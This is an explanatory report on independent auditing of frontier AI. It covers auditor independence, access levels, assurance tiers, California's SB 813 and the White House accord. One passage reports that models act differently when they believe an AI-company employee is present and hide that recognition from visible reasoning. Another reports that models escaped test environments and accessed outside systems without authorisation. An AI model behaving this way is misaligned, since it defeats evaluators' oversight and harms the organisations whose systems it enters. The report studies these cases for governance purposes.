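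*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has obvious gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the audited company owns a stake in them, but nothing expressly stops a competitor from controlling them. Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical evaluator whose father invests in the audited company and whose sister, who works there, offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation.

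These criticisms concern the rules and do not show that any evaluator has slanted a report. Some gaps would be easy to close. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. But many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. The proposed compromise would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the audited company but let a recent employee of a developer do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

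On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies to check whether developers were slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

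Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise their hosts. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

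Within a week of Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and others had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want all frontier companies to embed evaluators who control what they write. No frontier company should own or govern these evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Each company should embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. If one team became too friendly with its hosts, readers could compare its conclusions with those of the others, which might limit capture.

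### What each kind of access can show

An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company gives it too little access. The CV-ranking tool from the earlier examples illustrates what an auditor can learn from different kinds of access.

With black-box access, the auditor can submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and see whether the ranking changes. If women's names consistently lead to lower rankings, the auditor has found a problem without knowing how the tool works. If the rankings stay the same, the auditor has learned only that these CVs did not reveal a problem.

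An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model and its training data to look for causes. The data might show that earlier recruiters seldom hired people with employment gaps, and tests on the model's internals might show that it learned to do the same. With a chatbot, the auditor can also test a version without its safety filters to find out what users could do if those filters failed.

Company records and interviews can reveal what people knew and did. Emails might show that managers saw a poor test result and released the tool anyway, or an engineer might admit that nobody ran a test the procedure required. Kim and colleagues include interview questions for each role to find out whether the person carried out their responsibilities. Chiodo puts access to people first, arguing that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can do no more than an auditor with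 nothing.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US digital rights group, cites *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous evaluation also requires information about how a company trained and deployed its system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, is less definite. It says outside assessments can complement a developer's own "where appropriate", and that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This would let the developer decide how much the assessor sees.

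Another weakness of black-box tests is that a frontier model may behave differently for an auditor than for an ordinary user. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to, even on the same task. They gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised someone, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

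Chiodo proposes sampling a model's ordinary interactions when it does not appear to recognise a test. Steinhardt objects that such samples do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Sampling and testing could complement each other, since samples show how the model behaves in use and tests can cover dangerous requests that ordinary users seldom make.

### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access to their models. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions could train its next model to answer them.

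A pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August addressed both concerns. AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested a Gemini model inside a protected computing environment. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software used in the test, so it has an interest in presenting the pilot as a success.

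The method makes black-box tests harder for a developer to game, but evaluators still cannot inspect the model's internals, as they could in a white-box test. Nor can they learn from a protected test environment what managers did with earlier results.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. The costs in the table are their own very uncertain estimates, and the dates come from January 2026.

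| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Spends weeks or a few months testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Most of what the company says, including about its training and other systems | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable; best existing practice |
| 2: moderate | Spends months with partial inside access, repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026, with investment |
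| 3: high | Has full access to models, staff and decisions for several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Adds hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; perhaps late 2027 |

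Suppose a developer says its model cannot help someone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. At level one, the auditor could report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can. The tests would not cover abilities that only an expert could draw out of the model, or other models the company uses internally. At level two, the auditor could also repeat the company's own tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. A company that deliberately hid a model could probably still deceive the auditor.

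At level three, the auditor would track the company's use of computing power to look for large, undisclosed training runs. Level four is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety. Multiple teams, working independently of one another, would inspect facilities at short notice, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power.

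The independence requirements rise too. Conflict-of-interest disclosures are enough at level one, but from level three someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that in some other fields a level-one engagement would not qualify as an audit.

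The Illinois law doesn't specify a level, but it requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which an auditor would struggle to give with only the access typical of level one. An auditor working at level two could meet that requirement and still miss deliberate deception, so the public summary should state what the auditor took on trust. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends that auditors also disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

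Several people behind the levels have a stake in the market they would create. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to promote outside audits and formally announced it in January 2026. Its message, as summarised in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), is that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". AVERI is a non-profit, but it took part in the Gemini pilot and, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), endorsed the Illinois bill. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess models or insure AI products.

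### Who is competent?

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading figures. They found that, without common standards, outsiders could hardly verify claims that a product had been audited. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation.

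The field has since grown, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the safety of frontier models. Financial auditors and security testers could add to that number, but few know how to elicit a model's hidden abilities. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would make a competent team large and expensive.

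Liability could make the shortage of auditors worse. A developer might sue an auditor whose honest report lowered the developer's share price, so a small audit firm might turn down the riskiest systems, which most need outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, but not so broad that neither auditor nor developer is liable for harm.

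### California's register

California has gone furthest towards regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, the second of which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must publish a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, where members of the public can also report misconduct. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the Act without registering. Auditors must provide specified information and pay an annual fee. They must give each client a report with a signed statement that they followed the Act.

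Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. They may not conduct an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not stop their own employees from whistleblowing or punish them for it. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

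Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the Act, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates.

Earlier versions of the bill would have banned auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature removed both bans before passing the bill, so an auditor can accept a job offer from the company the day after finishing the audit. Someone who recently worked for the company may still have to decline the audit under the general rule on relationships, but the parties can argue about whether the past job is "reasonably expected" to impair independence.

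Registration is also weak evidence of an auditor's skill, since the digest mentions no examination or minimum experience. Gujarat required technical degrees, regular recertification and rotation, but still received false reports. California's register will make auditors easier to identify and complain about, but its effect on the quality of their work will depend on how actively the agency investigates.

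### Efforts elsewhere

Virginia has so far ordered only a study of licensing, under HB 797. The British government prefers to build up an auditing profession before regulating it. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), identifies problems with the quality of assurance, auditors' skills, their access to information, and innovation. The department plans to bring interested parties together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

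The EU's AI Office held a workshop on what makes an evaluator of general-purpose AI models qualified and independent, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The think tank interface wants the Office to create an accreditation scheme for these evaluators. The EU's code of practice makes an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, and a list of accredited evaluators could make that exception harder to rely on.

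Auditors have also begun to organise themselves through the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which promotes common standards and good practice. Membership is voluntary, so the association cannot stop non-members or expelled members from selling audits.

### An audit without a profession

Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028, a year before California must have its register in place. A Chicago Tribune column, which Bramwell (2026) republished as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but AI auditing has few of them.

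Supporters of the law can reply that the profession will grow once there is demand for it. Few people will train as frontier AI auditors, and few firms will invest in audit methods, as long as developers can decline to hire them. The usual comparison is with company accounting. US securities laws in the 1930s made audits compulsory for public companies, which greatly increased the demand for auditors.

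That history supports only part of the reply. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, so when Congress required audits it could rely on an existing profession with examinations and shared methods. Illinois has to create demand, standards and a workforce at about the same time. But only a few companies are large enough to fall under the law, and they have until 2028 to prepare. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels. The greater danger is that developers will easily find auditors whose competence nobody can judge.

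The federal government has left a similar gap. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which major developers agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would favour firms like it. The objection is still sound, because a reader can't compare two assessments without knowing what each assessor had to do.

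### An auditor of auditors

The United States already has an overseer for the auditors of public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. This private, non-profit body has legal powers to decide who may audit public companies, inspect the auditors' work and fine them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their audits and withdraw accreditation from those who did not meet the standards. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency and so compete with AI companies for staff. To reduce the risk of capture, its board would include many people from outside the AI and audit industries, and several governments could have a say in appointments.

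A second auditor could check an audit by repeating it with the same access. This resembles the surprise visits in Gujarat and could reveal bad work that a register would miss unless somebody complained. Repeating whole audits would be expensive, since even a level-one audit may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but an overseer could repeat selected parts of a random sample of audits.

The PCAOB is an incomplete model, however, because public companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Gujarat's results came from combining oversight with changes to how auditors were paid and assigned, so they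 do not show that oversight alone would work as well.

An overseer also could not fix a badly designed mandate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed systems of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as a mandate too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An inspector there could confirm that an auditor had calculated every impact ratio correctly while most employers still published no audit.

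In Illinois, the state receives only redacted audit reports. An overseer there could check whether a report contained the required sections, but it couldn't check whether the conclusions were correct unless legislators gave it the full report and a right to see the auditor's evidence.

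## Can auditing take the place of governance?

Auditors already do some of the work of governing AI, and a legislature can give them more of it. To replace governance entirely, they would have to take on at least seven tasks: setting norms, gathering information, judging compliance, permitting or stopping a system, punishing breaches, compensating people harmed by a system, and revising the rules. An auditor may have the skill for a task but not the authority to carry it out.

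### Seven tasks and who may do them

The retailer's CV-ranking tool had an impact ratio of 0.70, below the 0.80 its policy required. The table shows how much of each task an auditor could do in that case.

| Task | What an auditor can do | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Setting norms | Explain how each fairness measure would affect applicants | A legislature, or the retailer's managers for their own policy |
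| Gathering information | Collect shortlisting records and test the tool | The companies, which can grant access by contract, or a state that orders it |
| Judging compliance | Report that 0.70 is below 0.80 | The auditor, for the report; a regulator or court, for a binding decision |
| Permitting or stopping a system | Refuse or withdraw a certificate | The vendor, the retailer or a regulator |
| Punishing breaches | Supply evidence | A regulator or court; the retailer can also enforce its contract |
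| Compensating people | Estimate the size of the shortfall | A court, or the parties if they settle |
| Revising the rules | Report where the criteria failed | Whoever wrote the rules |

Compensation is the clearest example of a decision that takes authority as well as skill. The tool shortlisted 84 of 400 women. At the men's rate of 30% it would have shortlisted 120, so the auditor can calculate a shortfall of 36 women, or 12 if the benchmark is four-fifths of the men's rate. But the auditor can't tell which of the 316 rejected women lost a place, what that place was worth, or whether the vendor or the retailer should pay, so somebody with power over both companies has to decide.

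Changes in the law can give auditors more authority. A vendor whose voluntary certificate is withdrawn may lose some customers, but under EU law a notified body can keep some biometric systems off the EU market by refusing to certify them. Serious proposals to replace public regulation with private checking would therefore have the state delegate some of its power to private bodies. They differ in how much power the state would delegate and what it would keep.

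### The case for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that the state lend much of its authority to private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, a company that their scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the speed and technical skill to turn legal aims into requirements for AI systems. They say governments have therefore left the details to standards bodies and companies, which make choices about values that voters cannot reverse. For example, an ISO technical report on bias offers statistical measures for a problem that judges, juries and specialised regulators handle elsewhere in the economy.

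Their remedy is a market in regulation. A government would first set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieved that outcome. Every company in the field would have to hire a licensed regulator, but it could choose which one and switch later. The private regulator could write rules, monitor its clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. The government would keep checking results and could suspend or revoke a licence.

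These private regulators would do much more than audit. A government might prohibit hiring tools from producing unjustified differences between groups. One private regulator might then continuously analyse shortlisting records, another might inspect training data, and a third might ask a panel of people to judge sample cases. The CV vendor would compare their prices and how much work each would require of it. A regulator that invented a cheaper test would win clients, which would give it a reason to invest in better tests. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the same incentive, or the money to take risks on new methods.

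They also describe how the market could work for frontier models. A government would license firms to red-team models, which means attacking them to find flaws. A public expert group would judge whether a firm's methods justified "high confidence" that a model could not help terrorists make biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed firm by a fixed date, and the expert group would make its criteria more specific as it learned.

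The scheme could also work across borders. If Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each licensed the private regulators they trust, a developer could reach several markets through one regulator licensed in each. Each country would keep its own goals, and the three would not need a treaty to agree on what fairness means.

Hadfield and Clark think private regulators could make the state's job easier. Officials might oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. The regulators would also have a reason to expose competitors that won business by cheating.

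In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer could opt in to certification by a government-authorised private body. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) when customers misused its models. Ball would have these bodies examine whole companies instead of single models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. People could still sue under civil rights law, so a rejected applicant could bring a discrimination claim. But if the private bodies also took on algorithmic bias, Ball would extend the legal protection to cover it.

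### Where the market would need the state

Hadfield and Clark have a good answer to one common criticism of private rule-making. Under the EU's AI Act, a technical committee may end up deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable. In a regulatory market, the government would decide this, but only if it actually made the decision. If a legislature prohibited only "unjustifiable" differences between groups, the private regulators would have to decide which differences were justifiable, and unelected people would again be choosing between the fairness criteria.

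Governments may also be more capable than the argument assumes. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A state-authorised standards body produced these figures soon after China's rules on generative AI appeared. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody knows how the standard will affect the quality or cost of AI systems. The example therefore shows that a state can write specific tests quickly, but not that the tests are good.

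The scheme works best where results are frequent and easy to count. An agency could compare the accident rates of cars under different private regulators within months. Catastrophes are much harder to use as a measure. Suppose a careless regulator leaves its clients with a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. They would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without one, so the regulator's record would probably look just like a careful competitor's. The public expert group would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the technical skill that governments supposedly lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need to recruit people with that skill.

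Competition between private regulators could also fail. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators, and frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers. In their design, private regulators compete on cost and convenience, while the licence is supposed to guarantee quality. If the licensing agency is weak, a developer has an incentive to choose the most lenient regulator. The Gujarat results are a reason to worry about any scheme in which companies choose and pay whoever checks them.

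Hadfield and Clark also warn of two cases in which the state delegated checks without adequately supervising those who carried them out. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies judged the safety of investments without formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and the regulator's oversight was badly underfunded before two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

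As proposed, a regulatory market would still need the state. Legislators would set and revise the goals, and officials would license regulators and punish the bad ones. The proposal replaces many public inspectors with private ones, and it would fail if a government adopted it mainly to save money on oversight.

### What audits encourage companies to do

The case against relying on audits is older than the current interest in AI. In *The Audit Society* (1999), the accounting professor Michael Power traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. He argued that audits could not deliver everything people expected of them, and that they imposed their own values on the organisations under audit, often with harmful side effects. According to LSE, the London university where he worked, Power found that organisations were adopting numerical measures of performance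 to become "auditable".

The CV vendor could face this pressure. Suppose its staff have one free week before a release. They could talk to rejected applicants about whether the tool misunderstands career breaks, or complete the test records that a certifier will sample. The conversations might do more for applicants, but the certificate depends on the records. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* links the persistence of auditing to the audit trail, despite widespread criticism of auditing. Keeping a trail produces accounts that an auditor can check and shapes how people in the organisation are inclined to act.

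Some of this pressure is useful. Many companies in Schiff and colleagues' interviews had no inventory of their AI models, and a company cannot fix a tool it doesn't know it has. If the prospect of an audit makes managers compile an inventory, applicants may benefit, even though it is paperwork. Power's criticism applies when good records become the goal. That danger is greater if audits replace other kinds of oversight, because a regulator that also hears from complainants and whistleblowers can learn about problems missing from the records.

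### False credit

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence supports. In a German Marshall Fund paper on the subject, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that audits without clear standards can give false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) raises a similar concern about "safety washing". It argues that AI auditing needs governance mechanisms like those in aviation, nuclear energy and financial accounting, including ways to create audit standards. It also argues that auditors should examine a system's whole development as well as the finished product.

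It is reasonable to prefer the evidence from a weak audit to a company's unsupported word when the reader knows how limited the audit was and can act on that knowledge. An employer who learns that an auditor tested only one use of a hiring product can ask for more tests or buy another product, but a job applicant has no such choice and may never see the report.

The damage from audit-washing depends partly on what the audit allows the company to do. If the company only cites the audit in a press release, outsiders can challenge its claims, as Alex Engler did with HireVue's. But if the law treats the audit as proof that the company was careful, people who never relied on the audit may lose the right to compensation. Audit-washing is therefore a stronger objection to replacing legal duties with audits than to auditing itself.

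### Findings that nobody has to act on

Even an excellent audit only produces information, and someone else must act on it. The quality of the audit still matters, as Diakopoulos points out, because a company has a harder time denying responsibility if it can't fault the auditor's methods. But some effects of AI appear only after a long time, and an audit may miss them.

Companies sometimes respond to audits even when no public authority compels them to. The makers of face-classification software improved their products after researchers with no power over them published the error rates. In New York, by contrast, employers can publish a poor impact ratio for a hiring tool and keep using it.

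The effect of an audit finding seems to depend on whether anyone who learns of it has both a reason and the power to act. A customer may have both when a product works badly. But a hiring tool's customer is the employer, who may be satisfied with a tool that treats applicants unfairly. Better auditing methods would give applicants a more accurate account of the unfairness, but not the power to end it. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint about audit-washing because it applies even when auditors are diligent and honest.

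### Auditing as a complement

Mökander and Floridi, who followed the AstraZeneca audit, take a middle position, seeing auditing as a complement to human oversight, certification and regulation. They want governments to authorise independent agencies to conduct audits but to keep the final power to impose sanctions themselves, and they oppose a shift of power from the courts to private actors. They also think that excessively strict laws could stifle innovation.

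Treating audits as a complement to governance fits the division of tasks well, since auditors are good at gathering and judging evidence, while sanctions and compensation require public authority. But "complement" describes what audits ought to be, and they can be used in other ways. A politician can present an audit as a reason to do without a rule, or a company can present one as a reason for a court to dismiss a claim. Any proposal described as complementary still needs to be checked to see which public powers would remain after it took effect. California's legislature had to check this in 2025.

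### SB 813: certification as a legal shield

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his California bill, SB 813, with a plan for private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI systems. The state attorney general would designate these bodies for three years at a time, after reviewing their plans for keeping risk at an acceptable level.

Certification would have given defendants an affirmative defence if a certified system injured someone or damaged property. They could have defeated a claim even if they had been careless, but not if they had committed intentional misconduct.

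The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for the bill's April hearing, illustrates the consequences with a self-driving car. A developer obtains a certificate and sells its software to a company with a fleet of cars. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from either company unless it showed intentional misconduct. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation, but that would not compensate the family.

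The analysis also argues that the shield would give companies less reason to be careful. A company would have a reason not to investigate a certified product, because knowing about a danger might help someone prove intent. Certifiers could compete for clients by lowering their standards. Under the bill, each certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have changed the certifier's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, expected to be one of the few bodies qualified to certify. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal, although it would have protected developers only against claims over customers' misuse.

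Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI was changing too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could keep standards up to date while still answering to the government. That is a good argument for letting experts write standards and test systems, but it does not explain why a certificate issued before an accident should block an injured person's claim when the experts made a mistake.

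McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless it accepted evidence that the developer had not. The fleet company would have lost its protection, and the family could have used evidence of the developer's carelessness. An injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed few trial outcomes. It could still have discouraged some people from suing, or led them to settle for less.

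The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption either. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a new state commission would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), but the companies they certified would get no special protection in court. The bill then changed several more times.

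| Version | Who would assess AI systems? | What would an assessment do for a company in court? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private bodies that the attorney general designated | Defeat a claim, except one for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The same bodies, under state rules on conflicts of interest | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | IVOs that a new commission designated | Nothing specified |
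| July 2026 | AI auditors and IVOs, using standards the commission set or recognised | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |
| September 2026, as enacted | IVOs that the Government Operations Agency designates | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

### What the enacted law leaves to the courts

The enacted law contains neither the defence nor the presumption, according to the versions of the bill reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In a case about harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The audit might help a developer persuade a jury that it was careful, but it might also help an injured person, for example if the auditor had reported the fault and the developer ignored the report.

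Amendments in July added this clause, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The clause is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, had said courts could already do. They argued in 2025 that a company could always cite its compliance with good standards, and that a court should remain free to find the standards inadequate.

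The Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. It must also work out how to suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading statements and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under the law, no company has to hire an IVO, and the agency's criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

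The scheme thus offers no legal reward for taking part and compels no one to do so. TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill throughout, complained in January that the framework lacked "clear incentives". The Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested a different incentive, that customers and government buyers might trust certified products more. That could work for companies selling to cautious buyers, but a developer that already has plenty of customers, or expects a poor result, has less reason to seek certification.

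The late amendments also changed what auditors would examine. An earlier text defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted law refers instead to internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. Under the July version, IVOs were to judge whether systems achieved "demonstrable outcomes", while the final definition requires only expertise in assessing risks and identifying ways to measure them. Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to answer for outcomes, but California moved towards the process checks that Power criticised. An IVO may still choose to test how a system behaves.

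SB 813's proposal to combine certification with legal immunity met opposition from both trade associations and consumer lawyers. The trade associations worried about unclear criteria, the exclusion of industry experts and a clash with international standards, while the consumer lawyers worried about victims. The signed law gives the state a way to identify competent verifiers, and courts keep their power to decide who is liable for harm. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the new framework as voluntary. No state tried certification with legal immunity, so this history does not show that it would have made AI more dangerous.

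### The White House accord

Twenty days after SB 813 became law, the federal government chose an even lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

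- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also prevent models from hacking into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
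- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The emphasis on hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

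Suppose an external evaluator finds that a developer's controls missed two such incidents, and the board committee decides that repairs can wait until after the next product launch. The accord gives the evaluator no one else to report to. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a deadline, a penalty or a duty to publish the evaluator's findings, so outsiders may never learn which companies have appointed evaluators or what the evaluators found. Other laws still apply, and Illinois's audit duty will start in 2028, but the accord itself leaves all seven tasks to the companies and the people they hire.

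The accord also leaves important terms open, including the auditor's qualifications and independence, as Desai objected. The evaluator checks whether a company's controls work, so a company that sets modest goals for them could get a good report. The companies will set the standards at their own meetings. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would need a licence and have to meet goals set by a government, and the accord has no equivalent of either requirement.

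The people involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Trump compared it to a constitution, called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Amodei had been more specific in a June essay, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes. He proposed an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator. Qualified private third parties would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed to meet high safety standards. The accord says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, so both men could sign it while hoping it would lead to different outcomes.

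A voluntary promise can still have some value because employees, investors and journalists can hold the companies to it, and a board committee that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But this depends on the warning becoming known. In its present form, the accord relies on the companies to punish themselves for failures they may be able to keep private.

### What Enron adds

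The four layers closely resemble the way public companies check their accounts. Enron, a Texas energy company, had all four: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor, and an audit committee of outside directors chaired by an accounting professor. It still used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, and it went bankrupt in December 2001.

The layers of oversight were less independent of one another than they looked. Arthur Andersen, Enron's outside auditor, also did internal audit work for the company. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. The audit committee relied heavily on what Andersen and the managers told it. Other accountants were supposed to check the quality of Andersen's work through peer review, but Deloitte published a favourable review of the firm within weeks of the bankruptcy.

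When Enron collapsed, the law had required public companies to have audits for decades, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act against false accounts. But SEC staff had not reviewed Enron's annual reports for several years. A legal mandate and a famous auditor were not enough when no public authority was looking closely at either the company or the audit.

Andersen's reputation did not protect investors either, although it was among the firm's most valuable assets. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its audit business. The risk of such a loss did not restrain Andersen, which is a reason to doubt that competition would keep private AI regulators honest.

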